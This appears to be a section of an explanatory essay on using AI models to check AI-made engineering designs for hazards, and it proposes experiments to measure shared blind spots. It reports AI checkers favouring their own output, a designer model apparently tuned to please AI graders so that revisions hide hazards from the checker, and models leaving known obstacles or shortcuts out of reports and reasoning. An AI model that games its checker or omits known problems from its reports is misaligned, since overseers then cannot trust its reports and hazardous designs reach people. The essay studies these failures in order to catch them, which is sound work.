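An AI checker that shares a designer's false belief will accept the resulting error as correct, even if it has nothing like loyalty to the designer and doesn't know whose work it is checking. Hiding the designer's name from the checker takes little effort and is worth doing, but it would not remove this kind of favoritism.

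Newer models still seem to prefer their own output to better work by people. Epoch AI found this preference in six recent models that it tested on tasks from its own research (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). The tasks were not hazard analyses, but a similar preference in a safety review could lead a checker to rate an AI's familiar layout above an engineer's safer one.

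A second AI judge can miss the first one's mistakes. SAFARI used a model from another company to check its AI judge's scores for possible favoritism. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models acting as judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge. SAFARI's comparison with certified engineers was therefore the more valuable check.

The danger grows if the designer adapts to the checker. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives his impression that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Suppose 20 of 100 designs have a serious hazard and the checker catches 14. The designer revises those 14 until the checker approves them. If half of the revisions remove the hazard and half only hide it from the checker,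 13 hazardous designs pass, instead of the six that the checker originally missed.

### Leaving out known problems

An AI can also know about a problem and not report it. This can happen without a secret plan if training has taught the AI that reports listing fewer problems score better.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) describes two tests in which the new models were less likely than their predecessor to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool made these omissions much rarer.

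Google describes an accident with a similar result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Neither company was testing hazard analysis, and a missing file is very different from a burst tank. But the same incentive could easily arise in engineering. A company might train a design agent and deduct points for every unresolved hazard in its report. The agent could then improve its score by fixing hazards or by leaving them out of the report, and leaving them out is usually easier. It would be safer to have a separate checker list the hazards, with no penalty for finding them.

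Engineers can test for such omissions by giving an AI a simulation log that shows the water heater's outlet reaching 95 °C, asking it for a hazard report, and checking whether the report mentions the overheating. If the AI leaves it out of the report but can point out the 95 °C when asked, the omission wasn't due to ignorance.

### A safety tool that analyzed itself

When the STPA tool built by Tetteh and colleagues analyzed itself, the strong pair of models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, covered all eight safeguards, which the researchers call governance principles. The weaker pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, covered three.

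The researchers conclude that the models' ability is the limit, not the wording of the principles. The comparison supports this, but it doesn't measure shared blind spots, because the researchers knew what they were looking for.

A program scored the analyses by searching them for keywords for each of the eight principles. If a model had noticed another danger, such as engineers no longer reading the tool's warnings after the first hundred, no keyword would have matched. A high score is therefore no evidence that a model can find hazards nobody has written down, which an engineer with a novel design needs it to do.

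To show that models could derive the principles from a design itself, the researchers repeated the test on another AI tool, which reviews changes to software. The tool's description did not mention logging, fixed model versions or protection against hidden commands, yet the stronger models again covered all eight principles. However, the models' instructions still contained the principles. With the same instructions, analyses of an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone controller covered none of the eight, so the models weren't just repeating the instructions regardless of the subject. Most likely, the models can recognize where a principle they have been given applies. A hazard catalog would depend on this useful skill, but the catalog must already contain the hazard.

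### How to test designer and checker together

The most direct experiment would have one model design machines and then compare the hazards that the same model and a different one find in them. Song's experiment comes close, but its errors were planted and its designs were software and documents, not machines. In Schweidtmann's ammonia plant, the hazards arose naturally from an AI's design, but the same model did all the checking.

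A fair experiment needs at least two designers and two checkers. Song points out that when only one model produces the work, experimenters can't tell a better reviewer from a more independent one. Suppose models A and B each design 50 small machines, and then each look for hazards in all 100. The figures below are invented.

| Share of known hazards found | In A's designs | In B's designs |
|---|---|---|
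| Model A as checker | 60% | 70% |
| Model B as checker | 75% | 65% |

B finds 15 percentage points more of the hazards in A's designs than A does. The full table shows that five of those points arise because B is the better checker on average. The other ten arise because the models do worse on their own work, finding 62.5% of the hazards in their own designs and 72.5% in each other's. Someone who tested only A's designs might attribute the whole gap to A's blindness to its own mistakes.

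The answer key would be the hardest part. Engineers should write their hazard lists without seeing those from models A and B, then build some of the machines and run them hard, because a key written by a third AI could have the same gaps as A and B. The description given to the checkers should also vary. If both checkers miss the heater's misplaced thermometer when given the designer's file but find it when given temperature readings from a real tank, the fault is in the file, and using a different model would not have fixed it.
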